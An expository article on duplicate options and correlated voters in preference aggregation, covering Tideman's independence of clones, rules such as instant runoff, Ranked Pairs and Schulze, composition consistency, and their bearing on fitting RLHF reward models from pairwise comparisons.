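# Duplicate options and correlated raters in preference aggregation

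## Counting the same option or the same opinion twice

Preference aggregation means turning the judgements of many people into a single choice, ranking or set of scores. Voters do it when they elect a governor, and friends do it when they pick a place for dinner. AI companies do it when they pay people to compare chatbot answers two at a time and use the comparisons to train the chatbot. The mathematical study of these procedures, social choice theory, took shape in eighteenth-century France, where Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet disagreed about which rule a group should use.

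Any procedure for aggregating preferences can count the same option or opinion more than once. Sometimes the list of options contains several near-identical versions of one thing, and the extra entries shift the result although nobody has changed their mind. Sometimes several ballots express what is really one opinion, because the people who cast them took it from the same source or because one person cast them all. The two problems may need different fixes, since a remedy that works well for duplicate options can be seriously unjust when applied to people.

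### Ballots and three ways of counting them

In the standard setting, each voter ranks a list of options, also called candidates or alternatives, from best to worst, usually without ties. A voting rule combines all the rankings into a result. People who judge AI answers, usually called raters or annotators, seldom rank a long list. They see two answers and pick one, which is a pairwise comparison. A ranking contains a pairwise comparison for every pair of options on it, so much of the theory about voters also applies to raters.

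The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an example in which 21 voters rank four candidates:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Plurality, the most widely used rule, counts only first places. A wins with eight of them, even though the other 13 voters put A last.

The Borda count uses the whole ranking. With n options, a voter's first choice gets n − 1 points, the second n − 2, and so on down to zero for the last. B wins here with 44 points, ahead of C with 38, A with 24 and D with 20. Adding up the votes each candidate gets in head-to-head contests with every other candidate gives the same scores, and this method is more useful for thinking about duplicates. B gets 13 votes against A, 10 against C and 21 against D, for a total of 44.

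Condorcet proposed electing the candidate who beats every other candidate head to head, now called the Condorcet winner. Here that is C, who beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. An election may have no Condorcet winner, because majority preferences can form a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x.

So three reasonable rules elect three different people from the same ballots. They also use different information. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025) point out in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* that head-to-head margins determine the Borda result when everyone submits a full ranking, but don't determine the plurality winner.

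### From comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of using human judgements to train a chatbot. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe its basic form. A language model produces answers to a prompt, and raters look at two of them and say which they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a function that gives every answer a numerical score, so that its scores match the raters' choices as well as possible. In the last step they train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer x to answer y is

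$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)}}$$

where r(x) and r(y) are the two scores. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the scores under which the choices that the raters actually made would have been most probable. If x and y are the only answers and three raters out of five prefer x, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of 3/2, or about 0.41.

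Because the formula gives each answer a single score, it treats a three-to-two split as noise around a common taste, though the split may just as well reflect a lasting disagreement between two groups. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey of RLHF, describe the feedback as noisy, subjective and often heterogeneous. Fitting a reward model to it therefore means aggregating preferences, whether or not the developers think of it that way. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) compares the raters to voters, the answers to options and the fitting procedure to a voting rule. The procedure most resembles the Borda count. The average win rate links the two; it is the share of comparisons an option wins, averaged over all the options it could face.

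### One dinner, two duplications

Five friends are choosing between an Indian and a Chinese restaurant. Three prefer the Indian restaurant and two prefer the Chinese one. With two options, each first-place ranking earns one Borda point, so the Indian restaurant wins the Borda count 3 to 2. It also wins 3 to 2 under plurality and in a head-to-head vote.

Then one of them notices that the Chinese restaurant has two floors and lists the floors as separate options. (The idea comes from Conitzer and colleagues, who tell the story about plurality and with other numbers.) Everyone would rather sit on floor 1 than on floor 2, and nobody's view of the food has changed. Three friends now rank the Indian restaurant first, then floor 1, then floor 2. The other two rank floor 1 first, then floor 2, then the Indian restaurant. The head-to-head votes and Borda scores come out like this:

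| Option | Votes against Indian | Votes against floor 1 | Votes against floor 2 | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Chinese, floor 1 | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| Chinese, floor 2 | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

Under the Borda count, the group now goes to the Chinese restaurant. Five of floor 1's seven points come from its unanimous win over floor 2, which is part of the same restaurant. Average win rates give the same order, with floor 1 winning 70% of its comparisons, the Indian restaurant 60% and floor 2 20%.

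Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, identified a flaw in Borda's rule. An option gains when the list also contains a near-copy that every voter ranks just below it. Borda had defended his rule by arguing that each candidate a voter ranks below x should add equally to the estimate of x's merit. That is plausible if those candidates are distinct, but ranking above a slightly worse copy is poor evidence of merit, and the rule gives it full weight.

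*Obvious Independence of Clones* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much each copy helps. Suppose that P voters out of N prefer b to a, and someone adds a copy of b that everyone ranks just below the original. Then b gains a point from all N voters, while a gains a point only from the N − P who prefer it, so each copy improves b's position against a by P points. In the dinner example P is 2 and the Chinese restaurant started one point behind, so one extra floor was enough. In the paper's own example, a starts ahead by 62 to 38, and a single copy puts b ahead by 138 to 124. Even if b has just one supporter among 100 voters, 99 copies are enough for it to win. An election for public office will hardly ever include that many copies of a candidate, but a set of machine-written answers to one prompt could contain that many rewordings of a single answer.

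Plurality fails in the opposite direction, because duplicates split the vote. In Conitzer and colleagues' version, 52% of the voters prefer the Chinese restaurant but split evenly between its two floors. Each floor gets 26% of the first-place votes, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Tideman used this effect deliberately when he was 12. He was running for class treasurer against a girl called Michelle, so he nominated her best friend. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and the friend's 11.

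A duplicate can therefore help or hurt the option it duplicates, depending on the rule. Some rules avoid both effects, and Tideman named this requirement independence of clones. For the five friends, counting the same ballots by head-to-head majorities is enough, because the Indian restaurant beats each floor by 3 to 2, just as it beat the undivided restaurant.

With the floors off the list again, the choice is between Indian and Chinese. The friends vote through an app, and one of the two who want Chinese food opens two extra accounts (called sybil accounts in computer security) and votes from all three. The Chinese restaurant wins by 4 votes to 3.

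Switching to another rule is no help here. With two options, plurality, Borda and the head-to-head vote are all the same rule, and there is a theorem behind the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the result, which Kenneth May proved in 1952. It concerns rules for choosing between two options that work for every possible combination of votes and meet three further conditions:

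- The rule treats all voters alike.
- The rule treats both options alike.
- The rule responds positively to support: a switch of votes towards an option never hurts it, and breaks a tie in its favour.

Majority rule is the only rule that qualifies. The friends could drop the second condition and require, say, a two-thirds majority to switch from the Indian restaurant. Four votes out of seven would then not have been enough, but the same rule would also have overruled four real people who wanted Chinese food. A remedy aimed at the duplicates has to change who counts as a voter or give some ballots less weight.

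### Ten options, ten people

Ten identical options seem to deserve the weight of one option, while ten people with identical views normally deserve ten votes. Most of the difficulty with duplicates comes from this asymmetry.

An option has no stake in the outcome. The number of entries on a list depends on who drew it up and how finely they divided things, and the friends could have listed every table in the Chinese restaurant without learning anything about who wants noodles. Procaccia and colleagues make the same point about AI training: a new answer that closely resembles an old one adds little information about what the raters prefer. Merging the copies takes almost nothing away from anybody, though people may still care which floor they sit on, and a good rule lets them say so. Independence of clones allows the presence of a copy to affect which of the copies wins, as Conitzer and colleagues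 note, but forbids any effect on the options outside the group.

Voters do have a stake in the result. If ten friends want curry, the choice of dinner affects all ten, even if they all want it for the same reason. Merging their ballots into one would penalize them for agreeing. It would also give more power to people with unusual opinions, since nine people with nine different favourites would have nine votes, while a thousand people who share a favourite would have one.

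Votes that agree should normally all count in full, but there are two exceptions. One is the friend with three accounts, who has a single stake in the dinner but three votes. The other arises when the group wants to find something out, as a jury does. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than any one voter and approaches certainty as the group grows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem requires the votes to be independent of one another, given the facts. Suppose ten raters are asked which of two chatbot answers states the correct dose of a medicine, and all ten look it up on the same faulty web page. Together, their votes provide about as much evidence about the dose as one vote. If the question were which answer they would rather read, all ten votes would count in full.

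Changing the voting rule is a cleaner remedy for duplicate options than any available for correlated raters. One reason is that RLHF raters often judge an answer's accuracy and its tone with a single click. Another is that ballots do not show whether raters formed their opinions independently. Anyone with the rankings can check whether options are clones in Tideman's sense, meaning that every voter ranks them next to one another. But four ballots for the Chinese restaurant look the same whether they come from four people who decided independently, from one person and three who copied, or from two people, one of whom has three accounts.

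### Anonymity and homogeneity

Voting theory has two conditions that seem to bear directly on duplicate voters. The first is anonymity: if the voters swap ballots among themselves, the result stays the same. Under an anonymous rule only the number of ballots of each kind matters. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rule f is anonymous if

$$f(v_1, \dots, v_n) = f(w_1, \dots, w_n)$$

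whenever the votes w are the votes v in a different order.

The second requirement is homogeneity. Tideman defines it as the requirement that repeating the whole set of ballots any number of times leaves the winners unchanged, so a homogeneous and anonymous rule depends only on the proportions of the different ballots. Ding and colleagues argue that it would be hard to justify to voters that the outcome could change if each of them brought along a twin with the same ballot. Nearly every rule in the literature satisfies homogeneity. The exception they give is Dodgson's rule, which elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of adjacent candidates on the ballots to become the Condorcet winner, and they regard its failure as a pathology.

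Homogeneity applies only when duplicating voters leaves the proportions of the ballots unchanged. If all five friends bring a twin who votes as they do, the count goes from 3–2 to 6–4 and the Indian restaurant still wins, as it should. But if one friend who opposes the Indian restaurant votes three times and the others vote once, its share falls from 60% to about 43%, so homogeneity doesn't apply.

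Anonymity does apply, and it helps the cheat. If we treat the seven ballots as seven voters, an anonymous rule must return the same result as it would for seven separate people who split four to three. If we first remove the two extra ballots, the same rule, applied to five voters, returns the Indian restaurant by 3 to 2. Both procedures are anonymous and homogeneous, but they differ over who counts as a voter, which the two conditions take as given.

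The app could also keep all seven ballots and count each of the cheat's three as one third of a vote, which again gives 3 to 2. This breaches anonymity among the seven accounts but restores equality among the five people. Conitzer and colleagues think AI developers might sometimes have good reason to depart from anonymity, for instance where some raters have more experience than others, or where some have influenced others and their judgements are not fully independent. The right weight is easy to find when three accounts belong to one person, but much harder to find for three people who have read the same web page, whose combined weight should presumably be between one vote and three. The basic procedure for fitting a reward model makes no such adjustment. In the version that Procaccia and colleagues analyse, the algorithm receives the comparisons with no information about the raters, so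 three judgements from one person count the same as three from three people.

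## Clone candidates in voting and the independence of clones axiom

Because ballots show which options are clones, we can design a voting rule that duplicate options do not affect. Since 1987, the usual test of such a rule has been Tideman's independence of clones. Social choice theorists call this kind of condition an axiom, meaning a requirement that a good rule should meet.

### Clone sets and the two clauses of the axiom

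Tideman defines a clone set as a group of two or more, but not all, of the options, such that no voter ranks an outside option between two members of the group or level with one of them. Voters may disagree about which member is best and about whether the whole group is any good. The two floors of the Chinese restaurant were a clone set because each of the five friends ranked the Indian restaurant either above both floors or below both.

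Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, stated the axiom formally. Take a set of ballots P with a clone set C, and strike one clone c off every ballot without changing the order of the other options. Write f(P) for the winner or tied winners under the rule f, and P₋c for the shortened ballots. The rule is independent of clones if, whatever the ballots and whichever clone goes,

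$$C \cap f(P) \neq \varnothing \iff (C \setminus \{c\}) \cap f(P_{-c}) \neq \varnothing$$

$$x \in f(P) \iff x \in f(P_{-c}) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ outside } C$$

The upper line means that removing a clone never changes whether the clone set wins, and the lower line means that it never changes whether a given outsider wins. If a rule always names exactly one winner, the lower line is enough, since the clone set wins exactly when no outsider does. If ties are possible, both lines are needed, because the lower line alone would allow a clone to tie with an outsider on the full list and lose to the same outsider on the shorter one.

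Ties cause another small problem. If the organisers draw lots among the tied options, a clone set with three members in the tie has three chances of winning. Tideman's solution is to draw a voter at random and elect the tied option that voter ranks highest.

### Three ways to fail

Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues open *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* with the 1934 election for governor of Oregon, an example of vote splitting, where clones hurt each other. Joe Dunne narrowly beat Peter Zimmerman in the Republican primary, and Zimmerman then ran as an independent. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes to Zimmerman's 95,519 and Dunne's 86,923, although the two Republicans together had about 61% of the votes cast for the three men.

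The ballots recorded only first choices, so it is impossible to check whether Zimmerman and Dunne were clones, and some Republicans may well have preferred Martin to their party's other candidate. The vote-splitting explanation doesn't require perfect clones, though. If all the same people had voted in a two-man race, Zimmerman would have beaten Martin as long as slightly more than 62% of Dunne's supporters had switched to him.

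Berker and colleagues also give an example with 12 voters in which the clones are exact:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a1, a2, b, c |
| 2 | a2, a1, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a2, a1 |
| 3 | c, a2, a1, b |

Here a1 and a2 form a clone set. Under plurality, b wins with four first places, ahead of a1 and c with three each and a2 with two. Without a2, its two supporters move to a1, which then wins with five votes to b's four and c's three, so the clone set loses only because a2 is on the ballot.

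Under the Borda count, the same ballots produce the opposite failure, in which clones help each other. Voting theorists call this teaming. If a2 does not run, a1 and b tie with 13 points and c has 10. If a2 runs, it wins with 22 points, while b and c have 17 each and a1 has 16.

In the remaining kind of failure, crowding, the clones lose either way, but which other option wins depends on how many clones there are. Copeland's rule, which scores each option by its head-to-head wins minus its losses, can fail this way. Suppose one voter ranks x, y, z, another ranks y, z, x, and two rank z, x, y. Option z beats x by 3 to 1 and ties with y, so it scores 1. Option x has one win and one loss, so it scores 0, and y scores −1. Now replace y with three versions of y, which all four voters rank in the same order. Option x beats all three and still loses to z, so its score rises to 2. Option z still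 ties with every version of y, so its score stays at 1. The winner changes from z to x, although no voter has changed how they rank x against z.

### How instant runoff passes

Australia elects its House of Representatives by instant runoff, also called the alternative vote or single transferable vote with one seat. Each ballot counts for the highest-ranked option still in the race. If no option has a majority, the one with the fewest votes is eliminated, each of its ballots moves to the next surviving option ranked on it, and the count repeats.

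In the 12-voter example, a2 is eliminated first, with two votes. Both pass to a1, which then has five votes to b's four and c's three. Next c is eliminated, its three votes also pass to a1, and a1 wins by 8 to 4. Without a2, the count would have started at 5–4–3 and ended the same way.

Tideman proved that this happens in general. When the count eliminates a clone, each of its ballots transfers to another clone if one remains, because no voter ranked a non-clone between two clones. The non-clones' totals therefore depend only on which non-clones remain and whether at least one clone does.

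If the count eliminates an outsider while several clones are still in the race, that outsider had fewer votes than any remaining clone, and so fewer than all of them combined. It would therefore have been eliminated at the same point against one clone holding all their votes, so outsiders leave in the same order however many clones run. Once only one clone remains, it holds the same ballots it would have held if it had been the only clone from the start, and the two counts are identical from then on.

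The proof relies on full rankings. If a ballot has room for only three names, clones can fill all three places, leaving the voter unable to rank the other candidates.

Instant runoff has other faults that Tideman considers serious. It can eliminate a Condorcet winner, and moving a winning option up on some ballots can make it lose. Of the 13 existing rules he examined, only one other was independent of clones, and it produced a tie whenever the leading options formed a majority cycle. He therefore designed a new rule.

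### Rules that use the size of majorities

Tideman's own rule, Ranked Pairs, takes the head-to-head victories from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. The option at the top of the resulting order wins.

The 12-voter example contains a cycle. Both a1 and a2 beat b by 8 to 4, b beats c by 9 to 3, and c beats both a1 and a2 by 7 to 5. Between the clones, a2 beats a1 by 9 to 3. Ranked Pairs accepts the two 9–3 results, then the two victories over b, and rejects c's victories because they would complete a cycle. The final order is a2, a1, b, c. If either clone is removed, the other wins.

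This works because all the clones have identical results against every outsider. Suppose an order puts b between a1 and a2. It ranks b above one clone and below the other, so it contradicts the majority whether that majority prefers the clones or b. Moving the clones together removes the conflict, so, apart from ties, the rule always keeps clones side by side and treats them as a block.

The Schulze method, which the Spanish town of Silla has adopted for its referendums, compares chains of victories. In a chain from x to y, each option beats the next, and the chain's strength is the margin of its narrowest victory. Option x finishes ahead of y if the strongest chain from x to y is stronger than the strongest chain from y to x. In the example, a1 finishes ahead of c because its chain through b has a narrowest margin of 4, while c's direct victory over a1 has a margin of only 2.

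Clones can't strengthen a chain between candidates outside the clone set. If a chain enters the set at one clone and leaves from another, a single clone can replace that part of the chain without changing the margins of the links into and out of the set. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) contains a formal proof of independence of clones.

*Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) proposes a rule of the same name that finds the narrowest victory in every cycle, discards all of these, and elects whichever options remain undefeated. The paper shows that a victory of x over y survives exactly when its margin exceeds the strength of the strongest chain from y back to x, so the same shortcut explains why clones don't affect outsiders. In the example, the rule discards c's victories over a1 and a2, leaving only a2 undefeated.

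A rule based on head-to-head margins can still fail the independence of clones axiom. The minimax rule, which elects the option whose worst defeat is smallest, satisfies the axiom for pairs of clones but can fail with three. In Tideman's example, the clones w, x and y each beat z by 3, while w beats x by 9, x beats y by 13, and y beats w by 5. Minimax elects z, even though it loses to every other option, because each clone loses to another clone by more than 3. If w withdraws, x wins. A clone-proof rule has to ignore the margins between clones when it decides between them and another option. Tideman thought such cases extremely unlikely, and suggested that most electorates might reasonably prefer minimax for its simplicity.

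Ranked Pairs can also violate independence of clones when majorities tie. Tideman's proof covered only elections without certain ties between majorities, and he asked readers to look for a proof or a counterexample for the rest. Two years later, Zavist and Tideman published a counterexample with seven candidates and nine voters, in which many majorities have the same size. Candidate a wins under some orderings of the tied majorities when clones b and b′ are both present, but under none when b′ is removed.

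They repaired the rule by using one designated voter's ranking to break all such ties. This makes the rule fully independent of clones but violates anonymity, because it gives that voter a privilege. Holliday and Pacuit report that Tideman suggested restoring anonymity by running the count once with each voter as the tie-breaker and declaring every candidate who wins at least once a winner.

### Why Arrow's theorem leaves room for the axiom

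Independence of clones resembles the better-known independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the collective ranking of x and y to depend only on how each voter ranks x against y. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can satisfy this condition, turn every possible set of ballots into a collective ranking and respect unanimous preferences, unless it makes one voter a dictator.

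A closely related demand is that the winner should stay the same if a losing option withdraws. The 12 ballots show why this is too much to ask of any rule that follows the majority when only two options remain. Without a2, a1 beats b, b beats c and c beats a1. Whichever of the three wins, one of the losers can withdraw and leave the winner facing the option that beats it. For instance, if a1 wins and b withdraws, c beats a1 by 7 to 5.

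Independence of clones permits such a reversal, because b has no clone on those ballots. Zavist and Tideman describe their axiom as a weakening of consistency across lists of options. Because of cycles, no practical rule can be fully consistent, but some practical rules meet the weaker requirement and others don't. Meeting the weaker requirement is compatible with Arrow's theorem. Ranked Pairs respects unanimous preferences, has no dictator and works for every set of ballots, but it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

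### The argument for the axiom and its weak points

The argument for the axiom starts from the fact that a list of options is partly arbitrary and the people who draw it up often care about the result. Adding a clone provides no new information about how the outsiders compare with one another or with the options already there, so it shouldn't affect the outsiders' chances. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting. The complete case* (2009) applies the same intuition to the clones, stating that if an option deserves to win when it stands alone, some member of the group should win when several similar options replace it.

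The claim about lists holds in many settings. Tideman nominated a rival's friend, and Zimmerman put himself on the ballot after losing a primary. Near-copies are even easier to produce when the options are drafts of a text. Political parties limit the damage by nominating one candidate each, but Tideman points out that this also prevents the full electorate from choosing among similar candidates.

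The number of candidates supporting a cause sometimes reflects its popularity, but voters report that popularity directly, so counting the candidates as well would count it twice. Manipulation is less of a concern when a neutral body has fixed the list in advance, though someone still had to decide how finely to divide the options.

When a clone is added, every voter ranks it against each candidate outside the clone set exactly as they rank the original, so the only new information in the rankings is the order within the set. But candidates can be adjacent in every ranking and still be very different. Zavist and Tideman motivate their definition of clones by imagining candidates as points in a space of attributes. If voters see two candidates at the same point, nobody will rank a third between them. Zavist and Tideman acknowledge that the converse doesn't hold, since two distant candidates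 may look like clones because no voter happens to have the preferences that would separate them.

How often two options form a clone set by chance depends heavily on the number of voters. If five people rank three options at random, some pair forms a clone set about 38% of the time. With 20 people, this happens about 0.1% of the time. If every member of a small committee ranks two options next to each other, that is therefore poor evidence that the options are similar.

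When every voter ranks two candidates next to each other, this is much better evidence of their similarity in a large electorate than in a small one, but the definition of clones becomes too strict because one eccentric ballot among millions is enough to break up a clone set. Holliday and Pacuit discuss the 2000 presidential election in Florida, where George W. Bush beat Al Gore by 537 votes and Ralph Nader received 97,488. They find it reasonable to think that Gore would have won without Nader. Yet some voters would surely have ranked Bush between the two, so Gore and Nader were not clones, and a rule could satisfy the axiom and still let Nader's candidacy change the winner. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) discusses such near-clones.

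Adding a candidate can also break up a clone set, so whether two options count as clones depends partly on the other options. Suppose a conservative joins a race between two liberals and a socialist, and a few voters rank the conservative between the liberals. The liberals are then no longer clones, and the axiom no longer protects the socialist from the effects of having two liberals on the ballot.

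The most interesting objection to the axiom is based on the Borda count. A defender of the rule can extend Borda's reasoning about merit to intensity of preference, arguing that a voter who places many options between x and y probably cares a lot about the difference. This is sensible if the options are a fair sample of the possibilities, because a wide gap in value will usually contain more options than a narrow one.

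Suppose a town must choose between a tax cut and a hospital, and 55 of 100 voters prefer the tax cut. Someone then proposes a stadium. The 55 rank the tax cut first, then the hospital, then the stadium, while the other 45 rank the hospital first, then the stadium, then the tax cut. The hospital and the stadium are clones. Under the Borda count, the hospital wins with 145 points to 110 for the tax cut. A rule that satisfies independence of clones and follows the majority between two options must still choose the tax cut.

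If the "stadium" were really a second, slightly worse plan for the same hospital, the Borda result would be absurd, since the 45 voters would appear to feel strongly only because somebody submitted an extra plan. But a stadium is very different from a hospital, and the 45 may well consider both far better than a tax cut, while the 55 are nearly indifferent between a tax cut and a hospital. In that case, the Borda result reflects a real difference in how strongly the two groups feel, which the axiom forbids a voting rule from using.

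The rankings are the same in both stories, so a rule that uses only rankings must treat them the same way. The axiom in effect rules out treating adjacent options as evidence of how strongly voters feel. That seems the right policy when anyone with a stake in the result can add options to the list. When the list is a fair sample, the Borda defence has some merit, but asking voters how much they care would be more reliable than counting the options in between.

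### Choosing the right clone

Independence of clones guarantees that adding clones does not change which family wins, but it leaves open which member of the family wins. In the 12-voter example, instant runoff elects a1 even though nine voters prefer a2. Five voters rank the family first, and they prefer a1 to a2 by 3 to 2. The other seven all prefer a2, but instant runoff eliminates a2 in the first round because it has only two first-place votes, so in effect only the family's own supporters choose between the clones.

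Composition consistency, which Laffond and colleagues introduced in the 1990s, closes this gap. Suppose the options are divided into clone sets, where an option without clones counts as a set of one. The rule first chooses among the sets, treating each as a single option, and then chooses among the members of the winning set alone. A rule is composition-consistent if this two-stage procedure gives the same result as the ordinary count for every set of ballots and every way of dividing the options into clone sets.

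In the example, the family beats b and c in the first stage, and a2 beats a1 by 9 to 3 in the second, so a composition-consistent version of instant runoff would have to elect a2. Berker and colleagues prove that every composition-consistent rule is independent of clones, but instant runoff is independent of clones without being composition-consistent. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) applies composition consistency to rules that choose by lottery, which must then divide a family's chance of winning among its members in the same proportions as if they were the only candidates.

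The difference may matter in practice. Holliday and Pacuit give a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, which used instant runoff. Out of 100 voters, 37 rank the Republican first, then the Democrat, then the Progressive; 29 rank the Democrat, the Progressive and the Republican, in that order; and 34 rank the Progressive, the Democrat and the Republican, in that order. The Democrat beats both rivals head to head but is eliminated for having the fewest first-place votes, and the Progressive wins. Without the Republican, the Democrat would have won by 66 to 34.

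Holliday and Pacuit present this as a spoiler effect that independence of clones doesn't rule out, because the Republican isn't a clone of any other candidate. However, the Democrat and the Progressive are clones of each other on these simplified ballots, so composition consistency would have required the Democrat to win. Candidates are rarely exact clones on real ballots, so Holliday and Pacuit propose a separate condition, immunity to spoilers, that doesn't depend on clones. It requires that if x would win without y, and a majority prefers x to y, then adding y must not make both lose. Split Cycle satisfies this condition.

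Split Cycle nevertheless fails composition consistency, and so does the Schulze method. Berker and colleagues show this with an example of 15 voters. Six rank b, c, a, d; five rank d, c, b, a; two rank a, d, b, c; and two rank a, d, c, b. Candidates b and c are clones, and b beats c by 8 to 7. But c beats a, a beats d, and d beats b, all by larger margins. This chain of wins from c back to b cancels b's win over c, so both rules declare a tie between b and c, whereas a two-stage count would elect b alone.

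Berker and colleagues prove that Ranked Pairs is composition consistent when a designated voter breaks ties. The anonymous version, which lets every voter break ties in turn, is independent of clones but not composition consistent.

| Rule | Independent of clones | Composition-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda | No | No |
| Instant runoff | Yes | No |
| Schulze | Yes | No |
| Split Cycle | Yes | No |
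| Ranked Pairs, any order of tied majorities allowed | No | No |
| Ranked Pairs, one designated voter breaks ties | Yes | Yes |
| Ranked Pairs, each voter breaks ties in turn | Yes | No |

Composition consistency is more common among rules that depend only on who beats whom, not on the margins. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) lists several that have it, including the uncovered set and the Banks set, though these often leave more than one winner.

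### Repairing a rule with a tree of clones

A rule that fails can be replaced by one that carries out the two stages explicitly. But clone sets can be nested or overlap, so there can be many ways to divide the same list. Berker and colleagues use a PQ-tree, a data structure that stores all the clone sets of an election. The whole list is at the root, the individual options are the leaves, and each branching point divides a clone set into smaller ones. Their algorithm starts at the root, uses the original rule to choose among the branches, and repeats this within the winning branch until it reaches a single option.

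In the 12-voter example, the root has three branches: b, c, and the pair of a1 and a2. Instant runoff chooses the pair, then a2 within it. The method works for any rule that treats all options alike. It runs efficiently and preserves several good properties of the original rule, such as always electing a Condorcet winner.

In 1987 Tideman considered and rejected a simpler device of this kind, a preliminary search for clones followed by contests among them. He objected that the outcome changes abruptly at the border between ballots that contain a clone set and ballots that almost do, and he called such boundaries "ragged edges".

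The objection also applies to the tree. If one of the three voters who rank c, a2, a1, b moves b above a1, that ballot separates a1 from a2. The list then contains only trivial clone sets, so the repaired rule becomes ordinary instant runoff again and elects a1. Thus a1 goes from losing to winning because one voter ranked it lower. Instant runoff can produce this kind of reversal without any repair, but here the search for exact clones causes it.

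### Making the protection obvious

Candidates benefit from a clone-proof rule only if they trust it. Berker and colleagues suggest that mistrust may help explain why American parties still hold primaries before instant-runoff elections, even though running a second candidate wouldn't reduce a party's chance of winning. A candidate may withdraw for fear of hurting an ally or that supporters will blame them for a defeat.

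The economist Shengwu Li's notion of obvious strategy-proofness is a way to make this precise. A strategy is obviously dominant if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of departing from it. People can recognise such a strategy without working out what everyone else might do. In an ascending auction, for example, bidders can easily see that they should stay in until the price reaches what the item is worth to them. Bidding that amount is also correct in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, but it takes more thought to see why.

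Berker and colleagues apply the idea to candidates who are deciding whether to run and who prefer their clones to outsiders. Under any rule that is independent of clones, running is a dominant strategy, but not necessarily an obviously dominant one. They show that composition-consistent rules can achieve obvious dominance when the count follows the tree, with each family visibly competing as a single entry before its members compete with one another.

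Instant runoff did better on an earlier test by some of the same researchers. In *Obvious Independence of Clones*, Berker and colleagues asked whether a spectator with very limited computing power, following the count step by step, could see that a clone makes no difference. Instant runoff and Ranked Pairs passed, and the Schulze method failed. The two tests measure different things, since a spectator may be able to see that votes stay among the clones even when a candidate still has to reason about hypothetical races to know that running is safe.

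### When the output is a full ranking

Independence of clones has a counterpart for procedures that must rank every option instead of just naming a winner. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting* calls it clone consistency. The members of a clone set should stay together in the collective ranking, and merging them into one option should not otherwise change the ranking.

Composition consistency is harder to extend to rules that output a full ranking, and Berker and colleagues prove that no anonymous rule of this kind can satisfy it. The problem arises with just two voters and three options, when one voter ranks a, b, c and the other ranks c, b, a. Both {a, b} and {b, c} are clone sets, and if the rule treats all voters equally and all options equally, every contest between two options or two sets is a tie.

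If a is grouped with b, the pair ties with c, and a ties with b inside the pair, so the tied collective rankings should include b, a, c. If b is grouped with c instead, a must come before both or after both, which excludes b, a, c. The same ballots therefore give different results depending on the grouping. Letting one voter break ties would remove the conflict, since that voter's ranking would be the result under either grouping, but that voter would then count for more than the other.

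## Near-duplicates that are not perfect clones

Perfect clones are rare in large electorates. They are also rare among chatbot answers, because a language model often writes nearly the same answer twice but seldom exactly the same one. Extending clone protection to near-duplicates requires defining when two options are nearly the same. The definition can depend on whether voters rank the options close together or on whether the options have similar content, and options that meet one test don't always meet the other.

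### Close in rankings or close in content

Programmers usually measure how similar two texts are by comparing their embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. If we treat each list as an arrow in a high-dimensional space, the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the texts are. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point the same way.

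Procaccia and colleagues suggest using the distance between embeddings to recognise approximate clones among chatbot answers, such as two answers that differ only in a synonym for one adjective. They can't use Tideman's definition, which relies on clones being neighbours in full rankings, because raters compare only two answers at a time. Raters' choices are also noisy, so two answers that everyone values equally may have different records in these comparisons.

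Similar content matters only if it goes with similar value, so they assume that it does. For every rater i and every two answers x and y,

$$|r_i(x) - r_i(y)| \le K \, \lVert x - y \rVert$$

where r_i(x) is the value that rater i places on x, the right-hand side contains the distance between the embeddings, and K is a fixed number. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition.

Suppose a patient asks about drinking alcohol with a certain medicine. One answer states that it is safe, and another is identical except that it contains the word "not". Informed raters will rank one of these near the top of a list and the other near the bottom. If the list also includes some mediocre answers that fall between them, the two are easy to tell apart from the rankings.

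Text embeddings often place a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models placed the sentence closer to the negation, and the ninth had a tie. This was a single example. In a larger test, the paraphrase was closer 77% of the time when people had rated its similarity to the original sentence between 0.8 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they had rated it between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer slightly more than half the time.

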